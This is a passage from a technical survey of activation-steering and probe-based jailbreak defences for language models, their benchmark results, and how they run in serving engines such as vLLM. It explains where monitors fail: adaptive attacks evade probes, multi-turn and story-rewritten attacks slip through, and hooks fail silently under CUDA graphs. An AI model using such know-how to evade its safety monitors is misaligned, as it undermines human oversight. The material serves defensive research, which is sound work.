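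Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, propose Activation Boundary Defense, which keeps the numbers in a hidden state within limits. They compared the hidden states of 32,507 prompts and concluded that jailbreaks move hidden states out of the region where the model recognises harm, especially in its early and middle layers. To look for the edge of that region, they shifted the hidden states of harmful prompts in random directions. The model refused more than 99% of these prompts without a shift, but refusals fell sharply once the shift in the first layer reached a distance of 10 to 20.

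The defence changes each number x in the last token's hidden state to

x′ = α tanh(β(x − μ)) + μ,

where μ is an average measured on harmful prompts. The function tanh is almost a straight line near zero and levels off at 1 and −1. With μ = 0, α = 2 and β = 0.5, an ordinary value of 0.2 stays at about 0.2, while an outlier of 6 comes down to 1.99. The software applies the formula to every prompt, but it has most effect on those with extreme values.

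Gao and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings to try, to select the layers, α, β and the share of numbers to limit. The search maximised

0.8 × (share of attacks refused) + 0.2 × (share of layers left alone).

It settled on two or three layers per model, such as layers 5 and 12 in Vicuna-7B and layers 2 and 12 in Llama-2-7B.

Both teams tested Vicuna-7B, a model with weak safety training, on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection. Both used only GCG-style jailbreaks to prepare their defences. The table shows attack success measured by keyword matching, the only scoring method the two papers share. In the PAIR attack, a second language model rewrites the prompt after each refusal.

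| Attack | Without SafeInt | With SafeInt | Without Activation Boundary Defense | With Activation Boundary Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 92% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 88% | 2% | 94% | 56% |
| PAIR | 60% | 6% | 70% | 24% |
| DeepInception | 100% | 0% | 90% | 42% |

The teams used different versions of Vicuna and may have used different requests, but these differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap. SafeInt's protection carried over from GCG to other attacks, while Activation Boundary Defense stopped GCG completely but let through many of the others. Gao and colleagues claim in their abstract that Activation Boundary Defense blocks more than 98% of attacks on average. They report figures that average 98.4% for Llama-2-7B, if plain harmful requests count as attacks, but 75.6% for Vicuna-7B. They suggest that a model with little safety training has no clear boundary for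 the defence to enforce. SafeInt's results show that a defence of this general kind can still work on Vicuna.

On Vicuna, SafeInt also cut the success rate of TAP, another attack that uses a language model to write its prompts, from 84% to 8%, and that of requests translated into other languages from 30% to 4%, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. No attack succeeded against SafeInt on Llama-2-7B. A simpler defence that adds examples of refusals to the prompt did equally well there, but it cut the model's MT-Bench score from 5.80 to 2.91, while the score with SafeInt was 5.82. SafeInt also did better than SafeDecoding, which changes the probabilities of the next token, on most attacks against Vicuna.

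Neither defence did much damage to ordinary answers. SafeInt lowered Vicuna's MT-Bench score from 5.21 to 5.09. Activation Boundary Defense raised the score on Just-Eval, a similar test of general quality, from 3.28 to 3.33 out of 5. It increased the average query time from about 2.29 seconds to 2.30. These tests consist mainly of ordinary instructions, and neither team reports results on safe questions that merely sound dangerous, which a model is more likely to refuse wrongly.

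The two papers also disagree about whether a simple test can recognise harmful prompts. Gao and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts overlap in most layers and that no straight line separates them. They argue that earlier studies saw a clean separation because they used only about 100 prompts of each kind. If they are right, a condition based on one vector, as in CAST, will make many mistakes. But they judged the overlap from two-dimensional maps, and groups that overlap on such a map may be separate in the original space, which has thousands of dimensions. The linear classifiers in *SafeInt* used the full space, which is a fairer test, but their prompts were easier to separate.

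*JBShield* (2025) divides a jailbreak's effect into two "concepts", each represented by a direction in the model's activations. The toxic concept marks harmful content, and the jailbreak concept marks the features that lead the model to comply anyway. One component of the defence checks a prompt for both concepts, and the other strengthens the toxic concept and weakens the jailbreak concept in the hidden states.

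Average attack success over five models rose to 12% when the defence no longer strengthened the toxic concept, and to 13% when it no longer weakened the jailbreak concept, so neither half of the change is enough alone. Models differed in which half mattered more. Vicuna-13B became much more vulnerable without the weakening, while Mistral-7B depended more on the strengthening. An operator would therefore need to check both halves again before moving the defence to another model.

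### Letting a second model set the strength

A defence can also make the decision outside the protected model. In *TRYLOCK*, Thornton (2026) fine-tuned a separate three-billion-parameter model to read each prompt and label it safe, suspicious or an attack. The label sets the steering strength α to 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5 respectively. The protected model, Mistral-7B, then adds a steering vector at every second layer from 12 to 26. Thornton computed this vector by comparing hidden states for 100 attack prompts with and without an instruction to refuse them.

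The protected model also had extra safety training. Thornton tested the parts separately on 249 attacks and on 50 harmless prompts that resemble attacks:

| Defence | Attack success | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.5% | 34% |
| Extra safety training | 39.8% | 44% |
| Training and steering at α = 1 | 59.4% | 26% |
| Training and steering at α = 2 | 8.0% | 60% |
| Training and strength set by the classifier | 8.0% | 48% |

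Adding a step that decodes hidden text and replaces look-alike characters cut attack success to 5.6%. Weak steering was worse than none. Thornton doesn't establish why, but one suggestion is that it disrupts the refusals learned in training without being strong enough to produce its own. On JailbreakBench, which wasn't used in development, the version without text clean-up cut attack success from 52% to 11% but raised false refusals from 28% to 46%.

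The drop in false refusals from 60% to 48% is attributed to the classifier, but it is a difference of only six prompts out of 50. The classifier was also not very accurate. It labelled only 18 of the 50 harmless prompts as safe, and it wrongly labelled 45 of the 249 attacks as safe.

Some of the results contradict each other. Thornton lists 24 successful attacks out of 249 against the version without text clean-up, which is 9.6%, but reports 8.0%, which is 24 divided by the 299 attacks and harmless prompts together. No attacks succeeded at a fixed α of 2.5, yet the breakdown by label shows a 5.3% success rate at that strength among prompts the classifier marked as attacks. The models ran without random sampling, so the same prompts should have produced the same answers. The large fall in attack success is probably real despite these errors, but the smaller differences between versions may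 not be.

The second model also slows responses and uses more memory. Steering alone increased the response time from 120 to 132 milliseconds, and adding the classifier increased it to 180. Memory use rose from 14 to 18 gigabytes.

### Attackers who know about the defence

An attacker who knows that a condition exists can look for prompts that don't meet it. In the worked example, the attacker would only need to lower the jailbreak's similarity from 0.8 to below 0.7 while keeping its meaning. This may not require access to the model's activations, since each refusal or answer is a hint about which side of the threshold a prompt is on.

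The mildest published test is PAIR, an attack that adapts to the model's answers without using information about how the defence works. Luo and colleagues report that FGAS still protected Qwen3-8B and Phi4-mini against it.

Wu and colleagues gave the attacker much more access, running GCG and AutoDAN directly on Vicuna with SafeInt in place so that both searches could respond to the defence. Neither attack succeeded on any of the 50 AdvBench requests. On 50 JailbreakBench requests, GCG failed every time and AutoDAN succeeded on three. This is strong evidence that SafeInt resists these two attacks, but both searched for prompts that make the defended model comply, not specifically for prompts whose activations SafeInt would leave unchanged.

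*JBShield* also tests its defence against attacks adapted to defeat it. It modifies AutoDAN, GCG and a third automated attack, LLMFuzzer, so that each search also tries to weaken the toxic concept and strengthen the jailbreak concept, the reverse of what the defence does. The paper generates 50 prompts for each model and reports that the defence held up against all three attacks.

Thornton discusses attackers who fool the classifier or cancel the steering vector, but doesn't test against them and excludes attacks that use gradients. Gao and colleagues expect their defence to prompt new attacks, but they don't report any tests against attackers who target it either.

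### What each method needs from a serving engine

Most of these methods add little arithmetic, but they need access to the model at different points. A method is harder for an engine to support when it changes activations based on a value read several layers earlier. The engine then has to carry the decision forward within the pass, and for CAST also into every decoding step, separately for each request in a shared batch. Blum and colleagues have compiled CAST to run in vLLM, so this is possible. SafeInt and Activation Boundary Defense read and write at the same layer, so they have no decision to carry forward.

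| Method | Layers read | Layers written | Later write depends on earlier read? | Second model or pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | One of the first 15, or in the first half of a shallow model | Several later layers | Yes | No |
| FGAS | One MLP output, at layer 16 or 22 | One later layer, or three | Yes | No |
| SafeInt | Layer 12 | Layer 12 | No | No |
| Activation Boundary Defense | Two or three, early to middle | The same layers | No | No |
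| JBShield | Layers that represent the two concepts | Layers that represent the two concepts | Yes, on whether it detects a jailbreak | No second model |
| TRYLOCK | None, since the classifier reads text | Eight, from 12 to 26 | No, the strength comes from outside | Yes, a classifier with three billion parameters |

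## Reading activations and stopping the response

A defence can also read the activations without changing them. It computes a score from a hidden state, usually with a probe or named features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and refuses the request or ends the response if the score is too high. This doesn't affect the answers it allows, whereas steering can make an answer worse without blocking it, as it did with the maths problems.

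### From a hidden state to a decision

A linear probe's score for a hidden state h, z = w·h + b, is called its margin. The probe converts the margin into a probability of harm p:

p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A researcher fits w and b by collecting hidden states from examples labelled harmful (y = 1) or harmless (y = 0) and minimising the average of −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p). The penalty for an example rises steeply as the probability the probe assigns to the wrong label approaches 1.

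In the worked example, the disguised jailbreak at (2, 0.5) scored lower along the refusal direction than the harmless Python question at (1.5, 1.5). A probe can use a different direction. With w = (1, −1) and b = −1, the margin is 0.5 for the jailbreak, −1 for the Python question, 1 for the average harmful prompt at (5, 3), and 0 for the average harmless prompt at (1, 0). A threshold of 0.25 classifies all four correctly.

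One way to set the threshold is to fix the rate of false refusals in advance, as Anthropic does in its published tests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) sets each classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. With 10,000 conversations, the threshold would be just below the tenth-highest score.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) instead minimise a weighted average of error rates. They give a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity. False alarms on ordinary prompts get the most weight because attacks are rare in real traffic.

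With either method, the threshold is reliable only for prompts like those used to set it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports on a probe that blocked 1.8% of the harmless prompts used to calibrate its threshold. At the same threshold, the probe blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in a benchmark and 15% of those in a set designed to provoke false refusals.

### One check or a check at every step

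The operator also has to decide when to apply the rule. Language Model Security Modules (LMSM), which Zhang and colleagues built to run such rules inside vLLM, offers two schedules. A "checkpoint" policy checks once, after the 64th generated token, using evidence from the prompt, tokens 1 to 32, and tokens 33 to 64. An "anytime" policy updates its evidence after every token and acts the first time a score crosses its threshold.

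A single check at the 64th token takes less compute, but it misses anything the model writes afterwards. Some answers end before that token, so the operator must choose whether to release or refuse them. Checking at every step covers the whole answer but gives the probe many more chances to raise a false alarm. If each check had an independent 0.01% chance of a false alarm, a harmless answer of 1,000 tokens would have nearly a 10% chance of triggering at least one. The real figure should be lower, because scores for neighbouring tokens tend to rise and fall together.

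Smoothing the scores reduces the problem. During inference, Cunningham and colleagues use an exponential moving average,

mₜ = αzₜ + (1 − α)mₜ₋₁

where zₜ is the margin at token t, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the average responds. With α = 0.5 and a threshold of 3.25, a single margin of 6 among zeros raises the average only to 3, so nothing happens. A run of margins of 4 raises it to 2, 3 and then 3.5, and the rule fires at the third token. The software needs to store only one number per response.

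Training a probe for this purpose has a difficulty of its own, because the label describes a whole exchange while the probe must score each token. Suppose that two exchanges open with the same harmless text and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50% probability of harm for the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the penalty at each token by

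exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

where z̄ is the margin averaged over 16 tokens, the sum runs over the tokens of the exchange, and τ sets how strongly the weights favour the highest margins. The probe can then give the harmless opening a low score at little cost, while a confident alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange carries a heavy penalty. In their tests, smoothing and weighting each lowered attack success, and the two together lowered it most.

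A service that streams its answers can stop a response partway but can't withdraw the text it has already sent, so detecting a jailbreak late is of limited use. LMSM instead holds back the whole response until the model has finished, so that it can replace all of it with a fixed refusal.

### How much LMSM blocks

Zhang and colleagues released LMSM in August 2026 and have since revised the paper. They tested both schedules on Qwen3-4B, using probes that read the input to the MLP in layer 24 to detect 15 kinds of harmful content. The first three rows of the table show attack success, as judged by Llama Guard 3, and the last shows false refusals. All figures are averages over three runs.

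| Benchmark | No intervention | One check at token 64 | Check at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 39.4% | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| StrongREJECT | 6.6% | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| WildJailbreak | 43.2% | 6.7% | 6.3% |
| XSTest (false refusals) | 0.8% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

The policy that checks once does better on every benchmark except WildJailbreak, where the difference is small. Checking at every step stops a response much sooner, after a median of 14 tokens, and so acts on less evidence. This may explain its extra errors, but each policy has its own probes and thresholds, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the checking schedule.

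The team fitted the probes and thresholds on WildJailbreak's training split. That split contains none of the test prompts or near-duplicates of them, but its jailbreaks come from the same source. HarmBench supplied no fitting data, so it is a better test of whether the protection extends to new requests. The one-check policy's large cuts on HarmBench behaviours not used in development (from 36.2% to 2.2%, or from 50.1% to 8.4% with a second judge) suggest that it does.

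The policy intervened on 2.2% of 3,042 ordinary requests. Nearly all the interventions were on open-ended writing requests and questions, and none was on a maths or programming task. CAST, by contrast, steered most of the maths problems on Gemma3-4B. At a 2.2% intervention rate, a busy public service would still lose many answers.

In these tests, Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning before answering, and its responses could run to 16,384 tokens. The 64th token therefore probably fell within the reasoning in most cases. The same policy may work less well on a model that answers directly, because more of its answers would end before the check.

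Zhang and colleagues also compare LMSM with six defences that retrain the same model. The best of them, ThinkSafe, let through more attacks than LMSM on HarmBench (9.6%) and slightly more on WildJailbreak (7.5%), but fewer on StrongREJECT (0.3%). Its false-refusal rate was 2.8%. These figures come from ThinkSafe's own paper, and the two teams generated the XSTest answers differently.

### Rules that use named features

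An operator can also write rules without fitting a probe by using features that someone else has extracted from the model. LMSM supports a published SAE for Gemma-3-4B and a published transcoder for Qwen3-4B, neither of which was trained for safety. A transcoder resembles an SAE but is trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its features describe what the MLP computes.

Each rule names a few features and gives each one a threshold. It fires once enough of them have reached their thresholds at some point in the response:

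(1/n) Σᵢ [Mᵢ ≥ θᵢ] ≥ ρ

Mᵢ is the highest value that feature i has reached so far, the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and ρ is the required share of the n features. The six transcoder rules use 15 features out of 163,840, and the six SAE rules use 15 out of 262,144. The software computes only the 15 features it needs, which avoids most of the work of running the full transcoder or SAE.

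Four rules for each model cover categories of harm, and seven of these eight fire most often on their own category. The exception is the SAE rule for illegal activity, which fires on 33% of prompts about illegal activity but 37% of those about chemical and biological weapons. The transcoder's cybercrime rule fires on 89% of cybercrime prompts, and on its own it cuts attack success in that category from 46.5% to 1.0%, with a false-refusal rate of 2.7%. The SAE rule for chemical and biological weapons fires on only 52% of the prompts in its category and cuts attack success from 46.3% to 25.9%. An operator would want a fitted probe or another defence as well for a subject this dangerous.

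The remaining two rules for each model detect requests for book text and song lyrics, which safety training may not cover. Each rule fires on at least 92% of the requests it targets and on at most 2% of other requests. Most hardly increase false refusals, but the transcoder's book rule increases them by seven percentage points.

These rules are easy to test before use. One run without any intervention is enough to work out what every combination of rules would have blocked, because the highest value a feature has reached can only rise during a response. Zhang and colleagues found that rates predicted this way were within a percentage point of those under the deployed policies. An operator can also see from the record which rule caused each refusal, and so turn off a troublesome rule and keep the rest.

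### Screening live traffic at Anthropic

Anthropic's earlier defence, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used two separate language models, one to check the prompt and one to check the output as the model wrote it. According to Cunningham and colleagues, this defence increased compute by 23% and refused 0.38% of live traffic. They first replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the prompt and response together, because some harmful responses seem harmless without the prompt. The single classifier was more robust but used 50% more compute than the pair, so they looked for a way to screen most of the traffic with less compute.

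Their solution was a linear probe on the activations of every layer, joined into one vector. For a model with 46 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about eight billion for a separate classifier with four billion parameters.

The team tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, fewer than with the smaller of two text classifiers and slightly more than with the larger. Using fewer layers gave worse results. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. The true success rate may be higher than 1.4%, because the team counted an attack as blocked even if the probe fired only after the model had written something harmful.

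The system Anthropic built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses both kinds of classifier. The probe scores every exchange as the model writes. If its score passes a threshold, the software sends the exchange to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe's threshold can be low because a flag only triggers a closer check by the second stage. In a month-long shadow deployment ending on 1 January 2026, the system ran on live traffic without acting on its decisions. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

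The table compares the four systems Anthropic tested. It shows the compute each system uses as a percentage of what the oldest system uses. A jailbreak counts as serious if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight test questions about weapons in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
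|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. The improvement in refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the original system, but in their own table the older design has a rate of only 0.073%, and two of the systems without a probe refuse less often than the final system.

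The evidence on robustness is also weaker than the rates suggest. Testers found one serious jailbreak in the final system after an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts. At the rate for the two text classifiers, the expected number would have been 1.7, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Still, no tester found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got answers to all eight questions at that level of detail. All of these results come from Anthropic and concern only weapons of mass destruction.

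### When real prompts differ from the training data

Google DeepMind's probes are meant to detect prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. These prompts are hard to identify because attackers and defenders ask similar questions, and their questions resemble ordinary programming requests. The probes read activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and classify only the input.

Real prompts can be far longer than the examples used for training. The long ordinary prompts in Kramár and colleagues' tests averaged more than 900,000 tokens, while the training attacks had fewer than 10,000. A simple linear probe averages its scores over all the tokens, so a short harmful request can barely change the average for a long prompt. If 100 harmful tokens score 5 each and the other 899,900 score −1, the average is −0.9993, almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with no harmful tokens.

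The table gives error rates for two linear probes, the more elaborate probe the team selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash instructed to classify the prompt. The simple linear probe averages over all tokens, while the other takes the highest value of a moving average. The selected probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest.

| | Linear probe, simple average | Linear probe, moving average | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
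|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | | |
| Short ordinary prompts | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Long ordinary prompts | 0.5% | 13.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless conversations about security | 8.2% | 75.4% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Missed attacks** | | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks | 99.1% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns | 63.3% | 5.4% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
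| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 14.2% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simple probe misses nearly every long attack. The moving average fixes this but flags three-quarters of the harmless conversations about security. The selected probe avoids both failures without training on long prompts, which was 22 times as expensive. But this probe still misses a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns and over 40% of the requests rewritten as stories.

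The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language-model classifiers. Kramár and colleagues combined it with Gemini 2.5 Flash using two thresholds. The probe alone classifies cases where its score is very high or very low, and Flash classifies the rest. Anthropic's system, by contrast, never refuses an exchange on its probe's score alone. The combination cost about one-fiftieth as much as Flash alone and had a lower weighted error, though the uncertainty ranges of the two errors overlap.

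Google has used these findings in probes that now monitor user-facing versions of Gemini. The error rates above come from test sets, so they don't show how often those probes wrongly flag Gemini users.

### One check before a small model answers

Small models that run on phones and other devices may have no room for a second model. *GUARD-SLM* offers a defence for them that makes one check, after the model has read the prompt and before it writes anything. The software takes the last token's hidden state at a chosen layer and passes it to a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two groups of examples. It compares hidden states u and v using

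K(u, v) = exp(−γ‖u − v‖²)

where γ is a positive constant. The value is close to 1 for neighbouring states and falls towards 0 as they move apart, which lets the boundary curve around clusters of similar prompts.

Without a defence, nine kinds of jailbreak succeeded against Llama-2-7B 43% of the time on average. With *GUARD-SLM*, eight never succeeded and the ninth succeeded 0.74% of the time. *GUARD-SLM* averaged 0.43 seconds per request, while seven other defences each averaged at least 1.12 seconds. It is probably faster partly because it refuses attacks before the model generates anything.

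The near-perfect protection probably came from recognising familiar jailbreak formats rather than harm. The activation data included examples of the same nine kinds of jailbreak. In the first layer of Llama-2-7B, the classifier detected 100% of the prompts from eight of them, but only 53% of plain harmful requests. That layer has done little to combine the words into a meaning, so the classifier was probably relying on format there. In later layers it also detected up to 99.5% of the plain requests. The paper doesn't report a false-refusal rate, which an operator needs to judge the protection.

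*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* found a similar problem with a probe at an early layer, which was largely detecting the topic. It measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe scored 0.643 at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones and 0.866 at telling two harmless collections apart. Even a very high score doesn't rule this problem out, since *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites earlier work in which a score of 0.998 did not establish that a monitor had identified malicious content.

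### Attackers who know the monitor

Inputs crafted against a particular monitor can evade it. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a middle-layer probe blocked 89% of plain harmful prompts but none of 300 prompts from an attack that adapted to its target. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

The benchmark results for LMSM and *GUARD-SLM* therefore show only how many prompts from a fixed collection get through, and none of those prompts was aimed at the probe. An attack success rate of 3.3% on HarmBench is weak evidence of how well a monitor would stop someone who can study it and keep trying. Anthropic's tests come closer to that situation because people could adjust their attempts based on the running system's responses.

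A probe can be combined with a text classifier. Because the probe reads activations and the classifier reads text, one may catch a prompt that evades the other. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores on jailbreak attempts agreed less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a text classifier also blocked more attacks than combining the two text classifiers.

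Zhang and colleagues tested LMSM's one-check policy together with Llama Guard 3, which read the finished responses. They used a different model, WildGuard, to judge the results so that Llama Guard would not be evaluating itself. The first two columns show the share of prompts that led to harmful content being released.

| Defence | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | False refusals on XSTest | Added time |
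|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.3% | 8.9% | 1.1% | 9.6% |
| LMSM, one check | 1.7% | 4.6% | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| Both | 0.5% | 1.9% | 3.3% | 10.2% |

LMSM alone lets through about half as much harmful content as Llama Guard and adds less time, but it refuses more harmless requests. Using both blocks well over half of the harmful content that LMSM alone lets through, and raises false refusals by only about 0.3 percentage points. Running both takes barely longer than running Llama Guard alone, because when LMSM blocks a response, Llama Guard only has to process a short fixed refusal.

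These were the same fixed prompts, however, and Zhang and colleagues say it is still unknown whether combining monitors makes adaptive attacks harder. Anthropic's experience with its two text classifiers suggests that layered defences can make attacks harder without making a system secure. Paid testers in its bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for that system, but experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

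## Why ordinary hooks stop working in a serving engine

Researchers usually build the defences described so far in PyTorch, the Python library behind most open-weight models, where a few lines of code can read or change a hidden state. Code written this way does not work in the serving engine vLLM with its default settings. Ko and colleagues created their plug-in, vLLM Hook, in response to the question "Do your techniques work on vLLM?"

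### A hook in eager mode

A PyTorch model is a set of nested modules. Each layer is a module, and so are the attention and the MLP inside it. PyTorch lets outside code attach a forward hook to any module. This is a function that runs whenever the module finishes and receives the module's inputs and output. If the function returns a value, PyTorch passes that value on in place of the output. Steering therefore takes three lines, slightly simplified here because many layers return more than one value:

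```python
def steer(module, inputs, output):
    return output + alpha * r

model.layers[15].register_forward_hook(steer)
```

The hook works in eager mode, where the CPU runs the model's Python code line by line. For each operation, the CPU sends the GPU a kernel, a small program that does one piece of the arithmetic. When layer 15 finishes, PyTorch calls `steer`, which launches a multiplication and an addition, and layer 16 starts from the altered state. In the earlier worked example, this change makes the model refuse the disguised jailbreak.

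Eager mode is slow during decoding. Launching a kernel takes the CPU about the same time however much work the kernel does, and a decoding step processes only one token per request, so the GPU often finishes a kernel before the CPU has launched the next. If a step consists of n operations, and each takes the CPU a time c to launch and the GPU a time g to run, then roughly

time in eager mode = n × max(c, g)

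while the GPU's own work takes only n × g. Suppose, for illustration, that a step has 600 operations, with c = 25 microseconds and g = 10. The step takes 15 milliseconds, but the GPU is busy for only 6 of them. An engine that could avoid the separate launches would produce tokens two and a half times as fast.

### One decoding step in vLLM

vLLM prepares for this when it starts. A compiler first traces the model's Python code and produces a shorter sequence of kernels, partly by fusing neighbouring operations. A typical MLP, for example, applies a nonlinear function to one set of numbers and multiplies the result by another set. As two kernels, the first writes its result to GPU memory and the second reads it back. A fused kernel does both steps and keeps the intermediate result on the chip.

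The engine then makes a trial pass through the model while CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming GPUs, records the kernels. The recording, called a CUDA graph, holds the kernels in order, with their input shapes and the memory addresses they read and write. Blum and colleagues explain that engines record a graph for each of a fixed set of batch sizes, and that every replay uses the recorded shapes and addresses.

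Suppose that 27 requests are now waiting for their next token. The engine does the following:

1. It puts the 27 requests in a batch and looks for a matching graph. The dispatcher that vLLM uses has three options: a full graph that covers the whole pass, piecewise graphs that cover it in segments, or no graph.
2. It pads the batch to a recorded size, say 32 rows, and copies the inputs to the addresses that the graph reads. In vLLM's code, this preparation happens outside the graph.
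3. It launches the whole graph with a single command. The GPU runs every kernel in the recorded order, with no Python in between.
4. It reads the results, ignores the five padding rows, and picks a token for each request.

The choice in the first step depends on whether every request in the batch is decoding or the batch includes some prefill, a distinction drawn in vLLM's design document *CUDA Graphs*. By default, vLLM uses full graphs for decode-only batches and piecewise graphs for batches with prefill, according to an automated answer in the forum thread *Question about full cudagraph of FlashAttention-v2*.

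The function `steer` never runs in these four steps. PyTorch calls a hook when Python runs the module's code, which doesn't happen in the third step. The kernels pass layer 15's output to layer 16 unsteered, and the model answers the jailbreak. Piecewise graphs don't solve this, because compiled code has replaced the layer's Python code there too.

When a hook stops working, the engine may not report an error. A steering hook then no longer changes the model's activations, and a probe produces no scores. If the surrounding software treats unscored responses as harmless, it will release every response.

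A hook could also work on some batches but not others. According to the design document, full graphs no longer depend on compilation, so an operator can switch the compiler off and leave the graphs on. Python would then run the model's code, including any hooks, for any batch that matched no graph. A quick test on such a batch might suggest that the defence was working even though it was absent from most decoding steps.

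Recording the graphs again after every change isn't practical. Blum and colleagues found that restarting vLLM took 28 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 60 seconds for larger models such as Qwen3-32B, and that recording the graphs took about 70% of that time. During a restart, the service answers no requests, and requests in progress lose their cached keys and values.

### What a recording cannot repeat

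A hook can still work if it is attached before the engine compiles and records the model. If the compiler accepts the hook's code, the graph records the kernels it launches along with the model's own, and every replay runs them again. The addition in `steer` could work this way. But the graph keeps only GPU work, at the recorded shapes and addresses, and much ordinary Python code depends on more than that.

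A researcher would naturally write CAST's similarity test, for example, as a Python `if`. But the similarity is in GPU memory, and Python can't choose a branch until the value is copied to the CPU. CUDA doesn't execute kernels while recording them, so there is no value to copy, and trying to wait for one makes the recording fail.

If the condition is a value that the CPU already has, the recording succeeds but contains only one branch. Suppose the hook checks a Python variable called `steering_on`, which is false when the engine starts. The graph then contains no addition, and setting the variable to true later has no effect.

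New tensors, the arrays in which PyTorch stores numbers, cause a similar problem. If an operator computes a better refusal direction and assigns it to `r`, Python puts the new vector at a new address, but the graph keeps reading from the old address. A hook that appends each hidden state to a list also fails, because the append happens only once, during the recording, and each replay overwrites the same memory. Some tensors, such as a list of the tokens that scored above a threshold, have no fixed shape to record.

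Waiting for the CPU greatly reduces throughput even where the engine allows it. When Zhang and colleagues tried checking LMSM's rules on the CPU instead of the GPU, they had to switch off several of vLLM's optimisations, including asynchronous scheduling, in which the CPU prepares the next step while the GPU works on the current one. Those settings alone reduced throughput by 15% to 19% on Qwen3-4B. With 128 requests in the batch, checking the transcoder's features on the CPU reduced throughput to 22% of normal, and checking the SAE's features on Gemma-3-4B reduced it to 17%. Every feature value that the rules refer to makes the CPU and GPU wait for each other.

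A defence therefore has to be graph-safe, meaning it does all its work in kernels with fixed shapes and addresses and never waits for the CPU. The current version of vLLM Hook works this way by default and uses ordinary forward hooks only in eager mode.

### Which values a hook can reach

Even graph-safe code can only read or change values it can reach. A forward hook receives a module's input and output but nothing computed in between. In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason for building DMI-Lib, a library that exports internal values from a running model. Another reason is that the software that runs models offers little built-in access to those values. The table shows what they found in May 2026, including for TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's serving engine.

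| Software | Internal values it can return | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face Transformers | Hidden states, attention scores and next-token scores | No queries, keys, values or MLP activations |
| vLLM 0.17 | Hidden states for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check | Only during prefill, and only as part of that feature |
| SGLang | A limited set, through extraction features or plug-ins | Specific to the engine |
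| TensorRT-LLM | Values returned through a debugging feature | Specific to the engine, with a copy to the CPU that holds up each step |

The table's entry for vLLM is a narrow exception to Ko and colleagues' statement that the engine gives no access to its internal states. A probe that reads only the prompt might be able to use it, but a monitor that tracks the answer as it is generated couldn't. The interfaces in the table are also mainly for reading values, and steering has to change them.

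DMI-Lib gets around the module boundaries by letting a developer insert a HookPoint, a small module that copies the value passing through it, anywhere in the model's PyTorch code. On Qwen3-0.6B in vLLM, Yu and colleagues could copy the residual stream; the queries, keys and values; the attention output; the MLP's input, intermediate values and output; and the final next-token scores.

Ordinary hooks can't read the attention scores because the engine never stores them. By default, vLLM and SGLang use FlashAttention, a fused kernel that computes the scores in small blocks on the chip and discards them after use. A defence that needs these scores therefore needs a different kernel.

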